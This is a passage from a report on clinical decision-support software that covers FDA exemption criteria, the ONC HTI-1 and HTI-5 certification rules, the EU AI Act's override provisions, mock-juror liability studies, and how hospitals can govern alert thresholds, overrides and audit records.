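The law decides some of the design of the ward alert's layers and the buttons for dismissing it. In the United States, one federal agency considers how well a clinician can check decision support, among other things, when deciding whether to exempt it from regulation as a medical device. Another sets conditions for the electronic records in which these tools often appear. The European Union's AI Act deals with override more directly. A clinician who rejects a recommendation may also have to defend that choice in court.

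### Four criteria for software that is not a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software from regulation as a device if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (issued 29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and a vendor may satisfy the statute in another way.

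| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of measurements | Using a radiologist's written report | Analysing the scan itself |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | Using symptoms, test results and guidelines | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
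| 3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | A ranked list of arthritis treatments | An alarm for sepsis |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently | Treatments for kidney failure, with the guideline and how the patient matches it | Treatments for depression, without the full reports of the studies behind them |

How often a measurement is taken matters under the first criterion. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood results to suggest several intravenous fluids can qualify for the exemption, but software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration can't.

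Under the third criterion, a list of treatments is acceptable, even a ranked one, but a specific diagnosis or directive normally isn't. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

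A ranked list may leave less room for judgement than this distinction implies. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment were much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis at the top of a ranked list than one given as a single answer. A vendor that offers a list could therefore make its product easier to exempt but clinicians more likely to follow its mistakes.

### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

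The fourth criterion is the nearest thing in the guidance to a duty to explain. The software must be intended to let professionals examine the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the vendor provide four kinds of information:

1. The purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for.
2. The medical information it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
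3. A plain-language description of how developers built and tested the algorithm. This covers the general method, the data and the results of clinical validation, so that a clinician can judge whether the data represent their own patients and whether performance is untested or variable in some groups.
4. Relevant facts about the patient, together with what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

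The vendor can put the first three in either the software or its labelling, which includes the accompanying documents, but the fourth belongs in the output itself. A hospital should check what its staff will see, because a vendor could follow much of the FDA's advice in a manual that staff never read.

The level of detail should suit the user and the setting. The guidance also tells vendors to avoid information overload by prioritizing what matters most for the decision and making further detail available as appropriate. A layered explanation fits this advice. On the ward alert, the line about the nine-hour-old lactate result shows the nurse an unknown she can act on, while the description of the training data can wait in the full record.

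A vendor must describe the basis for a recommendation even if the software is complex or its details are commercially secret. The FDA also wants the clinician to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline. Some developers may need to run usability tests to show that their display meets the criterion.

In one of the FDA's examples, a well-documented product still fails. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its labelling gives the purpose, users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent. But the vendor doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record. It also doesn't describe how the cases differed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the development and validation data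 were independent. Finally, the clinician can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. The first two gaps concern transparency, while the third concerns the explanation of a recommendation for an individual patient.

In an example that meets the criterion, the vendor of a ranked list of cancer drugs supplies the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression software in the table fails the criterion because it does neither.

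The FDA's recommendations would help a careful clinician, but the statute's fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. It doesn't require that clinicians make better decisions with the software, or that the software have an override button. In the experiments described earlier, people who could examine an explanation often followed wrong advice anyway, so a vendor's claim that its product meets the criterion is not evidence that the product prevents over-reliance.

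A product that fails a criterion remains a device, and the FDA's device requirements, including review before sale, may apply to it. A vendor can therefore legally sell a model that nobody can readily explain, provided it meets whichever requirements apply.

### Urgent decisions and software for patients

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how well it explains its advice. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias. The argument is plausible for a junior doctor with two minutes to decide, but the FDA supports the claim about automation bias with a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference rather than recent medical research.

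In the FDA's examples, the allowance for a single appropriate output covers software that predicts a patient's risk of heart attacks and similar events, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. It covers software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute pain after an injury. It also covers software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not software that uses near real-time measurements to prompt immediate escalation during a hospital stay.

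In January 2026, the FDA changed its interpretation so that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The change makes little difference to urgent alarms, because software must meet all four criteria.

The invented ward tool would almost certainly be a device, because it warns of deterioration within a day and the first layer of its explanation gives the nurse an instruction. If it uses hourly readings, it also fails the first criterion. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor about the tool's regulatory status before discussing how many layers the explanation needs.

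The penicillin warning appears moments before a doctor places an order, but the FDA lists drug-allergy warnings among the functions that can qualify for the exemption if they also meet the fourth criterion. A prescriber can check an allergy entry in seconds, whereas judging a deterioration score may require examining the patient.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers also remains a device, because the third criterion covers only health professionals. The FDA gives the example of software that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes. It defines health professionals broadly to include nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers. However, under some of its separate digital health policies, the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for certain functions. A hospital that wants to show families the ward tool's output should treat this as a new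 use and ask the vendor whether the product's regulatory status covers it.

### What HTI-1 asked of record systems

American hospitals often use decision support inside electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for these systems. Certification matters commercially because providers must use certified technology to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (The National Law Review, 2026). In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having a certified record system (The Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

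The HTI-1 rule required developers to supply "source attributes" for decision support tools. For a predictive tool, these describe matters such as its purpose, training data and testing. ONC also calls the source attribute requirements the "AI model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). They applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of a certified product. Developers also had to manage these tools' risks and publish information about how they did so.

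HTI-1 largely let developers decide how to display source attributes. ONC had proposed that users should be able to reach them at least by direct display, a further click or a link. It dropped this wording from the final rule after some commenters warned that too much information on the main screen could make a product harder to use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). The information had to be complete, up to date and in plain language, but developers only had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which might not include ward nurses.

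ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out two other provisions, on who controls decision support. Under the regulation, a limited set of users could configure decision support according to a user's role. A hospital could use this, for example, to show a reminder to doctors but not to nurses. The same group could also choose which interventions to activate.

The second provision let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder that follows a clinical guideline. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the system had to be able to export a record of the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment. These records are useful for reviewing overrides, but the provision doesn't give anyone a right to override. It did not cover predictive tools, so the developer of the ward tool would not have to offer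 this feedback record.

### What HTI-5 removes and keeps

ONC published a further rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and its changes to decision support take effect on 28 December. The table shows the most relevant changes.

| HTI-1 provision | Under HTI-5 |
|---|---|
| Source attributes for predictive and evidence-based tools | Removed |
| Ability of selected users to access and modify source attributes | Removed |
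| Risk management for predictive tools | Removed |
| User feedback on evidence-based tools | Kept |
| Configuration by role | Not among the reported removals |

The National Law Review's list of paragraphs that HTI-5 deletes doesn't include the provision on configuration by role. But the rule also renumbers the feedback requirement, which is in the same paragraph as that provision, so other parts of the paragraph may have changed. A hospital that depends on configuration by role should check the amended text of the regulation and name the function in its contract. Developers can keep functions that certification no longer requires.

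ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change in December 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). In the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes.

Reports of low use are a weak reason to abolish model cards, though they are a good reason not to put one on every alert. Developers bore the cost of producing the information, so they had an interest in reporting that few people used it. HTI-1 also required access for only a limited set of users, and low use among clinicians is weak evidence of the information's value to those users. A purchasing committee might read a model card once and reject an unsuitable product, which would be useful even if no nurse ever opened the card.

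The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to them. A large hospital may have staff who can demand and interpret the missing information, but a small one may not. Every hospital that asks will also have to repeat work the vendor could do once.

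Commenters also warned that developers could turn removed functions into optional modules or premium features. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and might now see what they cost separately. In its economic analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. Hospitals could therefore take on more of the work without paying less for the software.

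ONC says it may address AI oversight again in a later rule, but a hospital buying a system now can't rely on that. It can ask for the contract to include the old source attributes and notice when they change. For the ward tool, the most important would be the patients in the training data, performance in patients like the hospital's own, known limits and the date of the last update. The hospital should also ask for a feedback record covering predictive alerts, since the certification rules have never required one.

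### Oversight under the European AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems. Medical software is generally high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, so the ward tool would probably be high-risk.

Article 13 requires the company that provides the system to make its operation transparent enough for the hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means of explaining the output. The hospital therefore receives information mainly about the system as a whole. Article 13 doesn't require an explanation for each patient or a particular method such as SHAP.

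Article 14 deals with human oversight and is much more specific than American law about override. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
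- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The power to disregard an output suits software that only advises. If a system places orders itself, the hospital also needs the safeguards described earlier, such as requiring approval before any action that staff could not reverse.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Only the hospital can give a ward nurse the authority to use a "dismiss" button that the vendor has built.

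Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from an organisation whose decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

However, this right applies only to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes the triage of emergency patients, but not clinical decision support in general. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore falls outside Article 86. A patient on the ward could not use it to demand an explanation of the deterioration score, although other laws may entitle patients to information about their care.

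The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A separate revision of the medical-device rules could have a larger effect than the delay. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. A hospital signing a contract that runs beyond 2028 should therefore include a term requiring the vendor to provide the means of oversight,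 whichever law ends up applying.

### How mock jurors judge an override

A clinician who has the legal power to reject advice can still face a negligence claim. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how members of the American public might judge such a case. Participants read about a doctor who received an AI system's recommendation and whose treatment then harmed the patient. The researchers varied whether the system recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor accepted the advice.

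When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not gain similar protection. This suggests that people consider both usual medical practice and the AI's recommendation. The results do not support telling clinicians that accepting the AI's advice is always the safer legal choice.

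In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

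If a nurse dismisses an alert after examining a patient who later deteriorates, the alert can look like a clear warning that she ignored, but less so to someone who knows that about 70 per cent of the tool's alerts are false. The hospital should therefore keep the tool's performance figures from that period, along with records of what the nurse saw on the screen and found at the bedside. These would help reviewers judge her decision fairly, although they would not guarantee her a legal defence.

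A hospital cannot predict from either experiment how a court would decide a real case. The participants read short written accounts and gave individual opinions. A real jury may hear days of evidence, including from expert witnesses for each side, and must follow the judge's instructions and reach a verdict together. The patient would also have to prove that a breach of the standard of care caused the harm. Many claims settle before reaching a jury, and many countries do not use juries for these cases.

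The studies may still show how clinicians' fears could affect their behaviour. A radiologist who expects blame for disagreeing with the AI may order another scan or accept a doubtful finding. A better on-screen explanation might do little to reduce such over-reliance.

### Requirements side by side

The table compares the main requirements. The European rows are based on the assumption that the proposed revision of the medical-device rules has not changed how the AI Act applies.

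| Regime | What must be shown | What must be overridable |
|---|---|---|
| United States: software exempt from FDA device rules | Enough for a professional to review the basis independently. The FDA recommends giving the purpose, inputs, development and testing, relevant patient facts and missing data | No particular control, but the professional must not have to rely primarily on the recommendation |
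| United States: FDA-regulated device, probably including the ward tool | Depends on the device rules that apply to the product | Depends on the device rules that apply to the product |
| United States: certified records before 28 December 2026 (HTI-1) | Source attributes, to a limited set of users | No general right to override, but users can give feedback on evidence-based tools |
| United States: certified records from 28 December 2026 (HTI-5) | No source attributes | No general right to override, but the feedback function remains |
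| European Union: high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Instructions that let the hospital interpret and use the output, including its accuracy, limits and oversight measures | People overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and stop the system safely |
| European Union: uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, from 2 December 2027 | The same instructions, plus an explanation for affected people who qualify under Article 86 | The same powers as for high-risk medical devices |

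## Deciding what can be adjusted, and by whom

A hospital that meets all of these legal requirements must still decide how high to set the alert threshold, whether alerts should interrupt staff, and whether nurses can rearrange their own screens. Rearranging a screen mainly affects the nurse who does it, while changing the threshold affects every patient on the ward. Before anyone starts using the tool, the hospital should therefore decide who can change each setting.

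Users can choose settings themselves, the software can load a default for each role, the hospital can set one value for a whole ward, or the software can adapt to what each user does. Most hospitals will probably need a mixture.

### Letting users choose

A user can vary a display through a settings menu or by opening another layer. This suits needs that nobody else could predict. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports interviews with perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during operations. They preferred optional, unobtrusive recommendations and wanted to be able to open the explanations both during and after an operation. Designers setting a default by job title could not know which operations a perfusionist would want to review.

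Many users may never adjust the display. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied people prescribing exercise with help from AI. Those who scored low on "need for cognition", the willingness to do mental work that nobody requires, were unlikely to ask for the AI's help when it was available only on request. Designers should therefore choose the starting display as if nobody will ever change it.

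If the software stores a setting on a shared computer instead of in the user's account, the next nurse inherits it without knowing.

### Defaults by role

The software can read a user's role from the login and load a matching display, such as the first layer for nurses and the second for junior doctors. Users don't have to find a menu, and the hospital can base the defaults on its needs table. Clinicians in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) made a similar suggestion, proposing more detailed explanations for less experienced doctors, although some worried that too much information would overload users.

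A job title can be a poor guide to what someone knows or is doing. "Junior doctor" covers someone in their first week and someone in their third year. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists alerts that relied on wrong assumptions about staff. One, meant to remind hospital staff to check a newly admitted patient's home medication, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another appeared when physicians started their part of a medication check before the pharmacists had finished theirs.

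Users should be able to switch to another role's display for a shift. Switching should change only what they see, so that a nurse who opens the doctor's view does not gain permission to order treatment.

### Settings for a whole ward or hospital

When the hospital chooses a setting, a patient gets the same alerts whoever is on duty, and the people choosing can consider more than their own convenience. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that asked its physicians which alerts bothered them most. The least popular was a warning that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time. Two hospital departments reviewed the answers and removed two other types of alert that they considered low-risk, including one that only told the physician that a drug was powerful. Physicians who could switch off alerts individually might well have started with the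 pharmacy warning, even though it tells them when no pharmacist will be there to catch a mistake.

A committee should not just count votes. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked physicians and pharmacists whether their hospital could turn off drug-interaction alerts that staff often overrode. Several of the reasons respondents gave for turning alerts off were questionable on safety grounds.

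Local settings can also drift from what the hospital intended. A ward might raise its threshold during a winter staff shortage and forget to lower it in spring. The vendor might update the model, and the old threshold might then produce twice as many alerts. After a few years, neighbouring wards may have different settings that nobody can explain. Each change should therefore have a recorded reason, an owner and a review date. If nobody renews a temporary change by that date, the setting should revert to the standard one.

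### Software that adapts to the user

Adaptive software records what a person does and changes the display accordingly. A simple version opens the second layer automatically for a doctor who always opens it. Buçinca and colleagues built a more ambitious version. First, 142 people did exercise-prescription tasks while the software randomly chose among four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation. The researchers then used the results to calculate which kind of help worked best given the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. They fixed the resulting rules before testing them on new people.

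In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people were significantly more accurate when the software chose their help to maximise accuracy than when they received other kinds of support. Choosing help to improve people's own skills was less successful, producing more learning than choosing it for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

The researchers could reward accuracy because they knew the right answer to every task, but a hospital often knows only what staff clicked. Having the software hide alerts that a clinician usually overrides is therefore risky, because it assumes that every overridden alert was useless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug-interaction overrides from 2009 to 2011 by the 62 primary care providers who overrode such alerts most often, and classed 338 of them (68.2 per cent) as appropriate.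 The other 158 overrides exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Software that adapted to these providers would have given the fewest warnings to the people who overrode the most. It also could not have detected its mistakes, because a clinician can't accept an alert that never appears. Copying clinicians' treatment choices would be risky too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment, as rated by a panel of sepsis experts, in only 47.1 per cent of decisions.

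Adaptation is reasonable for opening a layer that the user can close again, but not for deciding which alerts appear. The screen should also show when it has adapted and include a button to reverse the change.

### What control does to use and trust

A little control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied people's reluctance to use algorithms they know are imperfect. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

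Only 32 per cent of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many chose the model.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
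| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

Limits on the adjustments also improved the forecasts. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement.

A small slider might be enough to win over reluctant clinicians. But if two points of control satisfy people almost as well as ten, their satisfaction doesn't show that they have enough control to prevent harm. The forecasters had the same information as the model, whereas the ward nurse may have found a painful rib that the model has no record of. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, so the nurse needs to be able to reject the alert altogether.

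Beyond a certain point, more control may not increase trust. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers ten minutes to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data. Half could choose which measurements the model used and exclude values outside a chosen range. The others could only review automatic corrections and choose which to apply.

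Of the health workers with direct control, 84 per cent made the model more accurate, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Trust barely changed in either group, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.896). Both groups had some control, so this result is compatible with the forecasting experiments, where the large difference was between having no control and having a little. With 37 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

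Changing the training data affects other clinicians' patients, and one participant warned, "Incorrect changes can be too risky." Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that peers approve such changes and that the system let people track and reverse them. These safeguards are sensible even if they don't increase trust.

People may accept less control over each step if they can correct the result. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of a prototype that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them at home. Thirty-two people tried all three versions with empty or placebo containers, and 27 of them gave complete ratings of trust and control.

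| Version | Ranked first by | Trust (out of 5) | Control (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirms each record | 12 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Automatic, with undo | 17 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| Fully automatic, with no routine undo | 3 | 3.72 | 3.14 |

The fully automatic version did significantly worse than the undo version on both trust and control. The confirmation and undo versions did not differ significantly, so the results don't establish that undo is better than asking first. The study also measured people's impressions of a short session, not whether they took the right medicine.

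The averages do not reflect the views of an important minority. You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, and five preferred full automation. Repeated confirmation was a burden for people with poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands. Some of these five still wanted to confirm unusual events, such as a possible wrong medicine or a change of dose. The most popular setting would therefore have been wrong for some of the people who needed the most help. Hospital staff also differ in eyesight and hearing, so text size and contrast should be adjustable even if little else is.

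### Personalised or fixed explanations

No published trial appears to directly compare personalised explanations with fixed ones in clinical work. The closest study, *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), compared two displays for predicting sepsis. One gave a fixed summary of the main factors with a written interpretation, and the other let clinicians investigate the prediction interactively. Seventeen clinicians used both displays, with three cases on each, and one prediction in every three was wrong.

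Clinicians found the fixed display easier and faster to use than the interactive one. Their accuracy was similar, at 72.5 per cent with the fixed display and 74.5 per cent with the interactive one. Among clinicians with intensive-care experience, 86 per cent resisted the wrong prediction whichever display they used. Among those without it, 50 per cent resisted with the fixed display and 20 per cent with the interactive one.

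These percentages fit a split of seven experienced and ten less experienced clinicians, so the fall amounts to three people. The researchers did not test it for significance. It is still a reason to be careful with the popular idea of giving juniors more detail, because an interactive display might give them more ways to convince themselves that the AI is right. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple, structured default with interactive features on request, which is close to the layered display for the ward.

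Tailoring explanations to personality has even less support. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or harmless, and recorded their age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness, a trait related to curiosity about new ideas, were associated with how well people actually understood the system. The task required no professional knowledge, so the study can't show whether nurses and specialists need different explanations, but it gives hospitals no good reason to collect personality data about their staff.

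### What individuals can change

Individual users can safely control a setting if a bad choice affects only their own screen and they can easily notice and reverse it. The order of details in the second layer meets this test. An intensive-care specialist might put the trend at the top, while a junior doctor might start with the latest blood results. The first line of the alert should stay the same for everyone in the same role, because whatever comes first can influence what users consider, as the mention of diuretics did in the sepsis experiment.

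Users should be able to adjust some wording, such as choosing "RR" or "breathing rate", but the estimate and the instruction should not change, because the nurse and doctor have to discuss them on the phone. Users can also decide how many layers to open, because only they know how much time they have. The best argument against letting them decide is the sepsis study's results for less experienced clinicians, so the hospital should test the deeper layers with junior staff before offering them.

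Even otherwise harmless choices cause problems when colleagues can't find information on each other's screens. A button that restores the standard display would solve most of this.

### What a clinical committee should decide

A committee should set the alert threshold and the degree of interruption, because patients bear the risk when these are set badly. A nurse who silences alerts to have a quieter shift may never learn which patient the alerts would have helped. The main argument against a committee is that it may meet once a month and its members may not be the people who hear the alerts at night. It should therefore include someone who works nights, and a named senior clinician should be able to make an urgent change that expires at the next meeting.

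Suppose that staff complain about false alerts and the committee considers a higher threshold. For the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate, the results would be:

| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 38 |
| All alerts | 135 | 68 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 44% |
| Deteriorating patients with no alert | 10 | 20 |

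Staff would receive half as many alerts, and each would be more likely to be correct, but the number of missed patients would double. The hospital would avoid 57 false alerts and miss ten more patients. If checking a false alert takes ten minutes, the higher threshold saves 57 minutes for each extra patient missed. Most committees would probably accept that much extra work to find the patient.

The calculation assumes that staff act on every alert. If alert fatigue means that they act on only 60 per cent of the 40 correct alerts at the current threshold, 24 patients get help. At the higher threshold, staff would have to act on 80 per cent of the 30 correct alerts to help the same number. Even if they acted on all 30, raising the threshold would help more patients only if staff now act on fewer than 75 per cent of correct alerts. The committee should measure the current percentage before it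 votes.

It could also keep the current threshold but let only the 68 highest-risk alerts interrupt staff, and put the other 67 on a list. Ten of those 67 patients, or 15 per cent, will deteriorate, three times the ward average. This could work well if checking the list is somebody's job, but otherwise staff may still miss those ten patients.

Wards may need different thresholds because they have different patients and staffing, but nurses on the same ward should use the same one. If the night nurse could set her own threshold at 25 per cent, the patient with an estimated risk of 21 per cent would trigger no alert until someone with a lower threshold came on duty. Without the nine-hour-old lactate result, the estimate would have been 26 per cent, which would have triggered the alert.

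### What should stay fixed

That patient also shows why users should not be able to turn off warnings about missing or old data. If the warning appears only on alerts, an old result that lowers the score can hide both the alert and the warning. The software should therefore put a warning on the patient list whenever a missing or old result could move the patient across the threshold. Warnings about trivial gaps may cause alert fatigue. The committee can reduce this by deciding how old each type of result may be, but it should not be able to remove the warning.

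The override control should also be the same for everyone and in the same place on every screen, because staff move between wards and may need it in a hurry. The warfarin trial showed why even a hard stop needs a quick way past it, although some hospitals will want to remove the override for particularly dangerous orders.

Nobody should be able to switch off or edit the audit record, which stores what the user saw, the settings at the time and what the user did. Without it, the hospital could not tell whether a nurse had ignored a warning or had never received one. Because the record can discourage staff from overriding the system's advice, the hospital should limit who can read it and for what purpose. If an entry is wrong, staff can add a correction but should leave the original in place.

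"Fixed" here means that the settings menu has no switch for these functions. The vendor and hospital can still improve them in a new version, after testing it.

### A settings sheet for the ward

This sheet applies these rules to the three users of the ward tool. The safety lead is responsible for the safety of the hospital's clinical software.

| Setting | Ward nurse | Junior doctor | Intensive-care specialist | Who approves a change | Who records it |
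|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening display | First layer | Second layer, on the patient list | Second layer, with a link to the full record | Committee for the default; each user for their own account | Committee secretary for the default; software for users' choices |
| Order of details, abbreviations and text size | Own choice | Own choice | Own choice | The user | Software |
| Alert threshold | Ward standard | Ward standard | Ward standard | Committee | Committee secretary, with the reason, expected missed patients and review date |
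| Interruption | Sound and message | Message when the nurse escalates | None; opens the record when called | Committee | Committee secretary, with the reason and review date |
| Pausing alerts for one patient | Can ask a doctor | Can ask the specialist | Can pause them until a set time | The specialist | Software, with the specialist's reason and the end time |
| Missing-data warning | Always on | Always on | Always on | Safety lead, only for a tested new version | Safety lead, in the release record |
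| Override | Dismiss with a reason | Dismiss with a reason | Dismiss with a reason | Safety lead, only for a tested new version | Safety lead, in the release record |
| Audit record | Always on; can read own entries | Always on; can read own entries | Always on; can read own entries | Safety lead, only for a tested new version | Safety lead, in the release record |

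## How expectations shape trust and acceptance

New users form a view of the ward tool before their first alert, based on colleagues' accounts, the vendor's demonstration or the last software the hospital bought. If three alerts in ten are correct, a nurse who expected nine will feel let down, while a colleague who expected one may be pleasantly surprised. The tool's settings won't change these initial expectations, so the hospital has to address them separately.

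### Starting and carrying on

Technology-acceptance models mainly explain why people start using a system. *The Digital Transformation of Healthcare Through Intelligent Technologies* (Marinescu, Oncioiu and Ghibanu, 2025) outlines the two best-known versions. In the Technology Acceptance Model of 1989, people intend to use a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. A broader theory from 2003 adds social influence, such as encouragement from colleagues, and practical conditions, such as working equipment. These models predict that a ward nurse will want to use the tool if she expects it to help her spot sick patients and its alerts to be readable at a glance, if senior nurses approve of it, and if the computers work.

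Expectation confirmation explains why people keep using a technology. Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the idea from marketing research on why customers buy a product again. According to *Students’ satisfaction and continued intention toward e-learning*, confirmation is how closely users think a technology's performance matches their expectations. A good match makes the technology seem more useful and its users more satisfied, and satisfied users intend to keep using it. *Investigating Patients' Continuance Intention Toward Conversational Agents in Outpatient Departments* points out that first use depends mostly on what people have heard from others, whereas continued use depends on their own experience.

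The two accounts have conflicting implications for how a hospital should publicize a tool. If the vendor exaggerates what the tool can do, more staff will try it, but more will also be disappointed. Staff may be pleased with a tool the hospital has played down, but fewer will try it. Giving staff the real performance figures avoids both problems, even if it persuades fewer of them in the first week.

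Researchers have tested expectation confirmation mostly on customers, students and patients. *Factors Influencing the Use of Health Information Exchange by Physicians* is an exception, based on 528 questionnaires from physicians who used a Taiwanese record-sharing system. It examined two functions, one that loaded data in advance and one for manual searches. Satisfaction and attitude were linked to physicians' intention to keep using both, but perceived usefulness was linked only to their intention to keep using the first.

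Neither account predicts appropriate reliance. A nurse who follows every alert, right or wrong, could be a satisfied and loyal user, and she would count as a success under both.

### From intention to use

Marinescu and colleagues tested an acceptance model for AI decision support on 440 health professionals in Romania between November 2024 and February 2025. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5, including statements about their intention to use such systems. Expected benefits had the strongest link with intention (0.523), followed by general attitude (0.493), support from management and guidelines (0.476), and perceived control and transparency (0.447). A value of 0.523 means that intention is about half a standard deviation higher when the rating of benefits is one standard deviation higher and the other factors are held constant. Together, the factors accounted for 60 per cent of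 the variation in intention.

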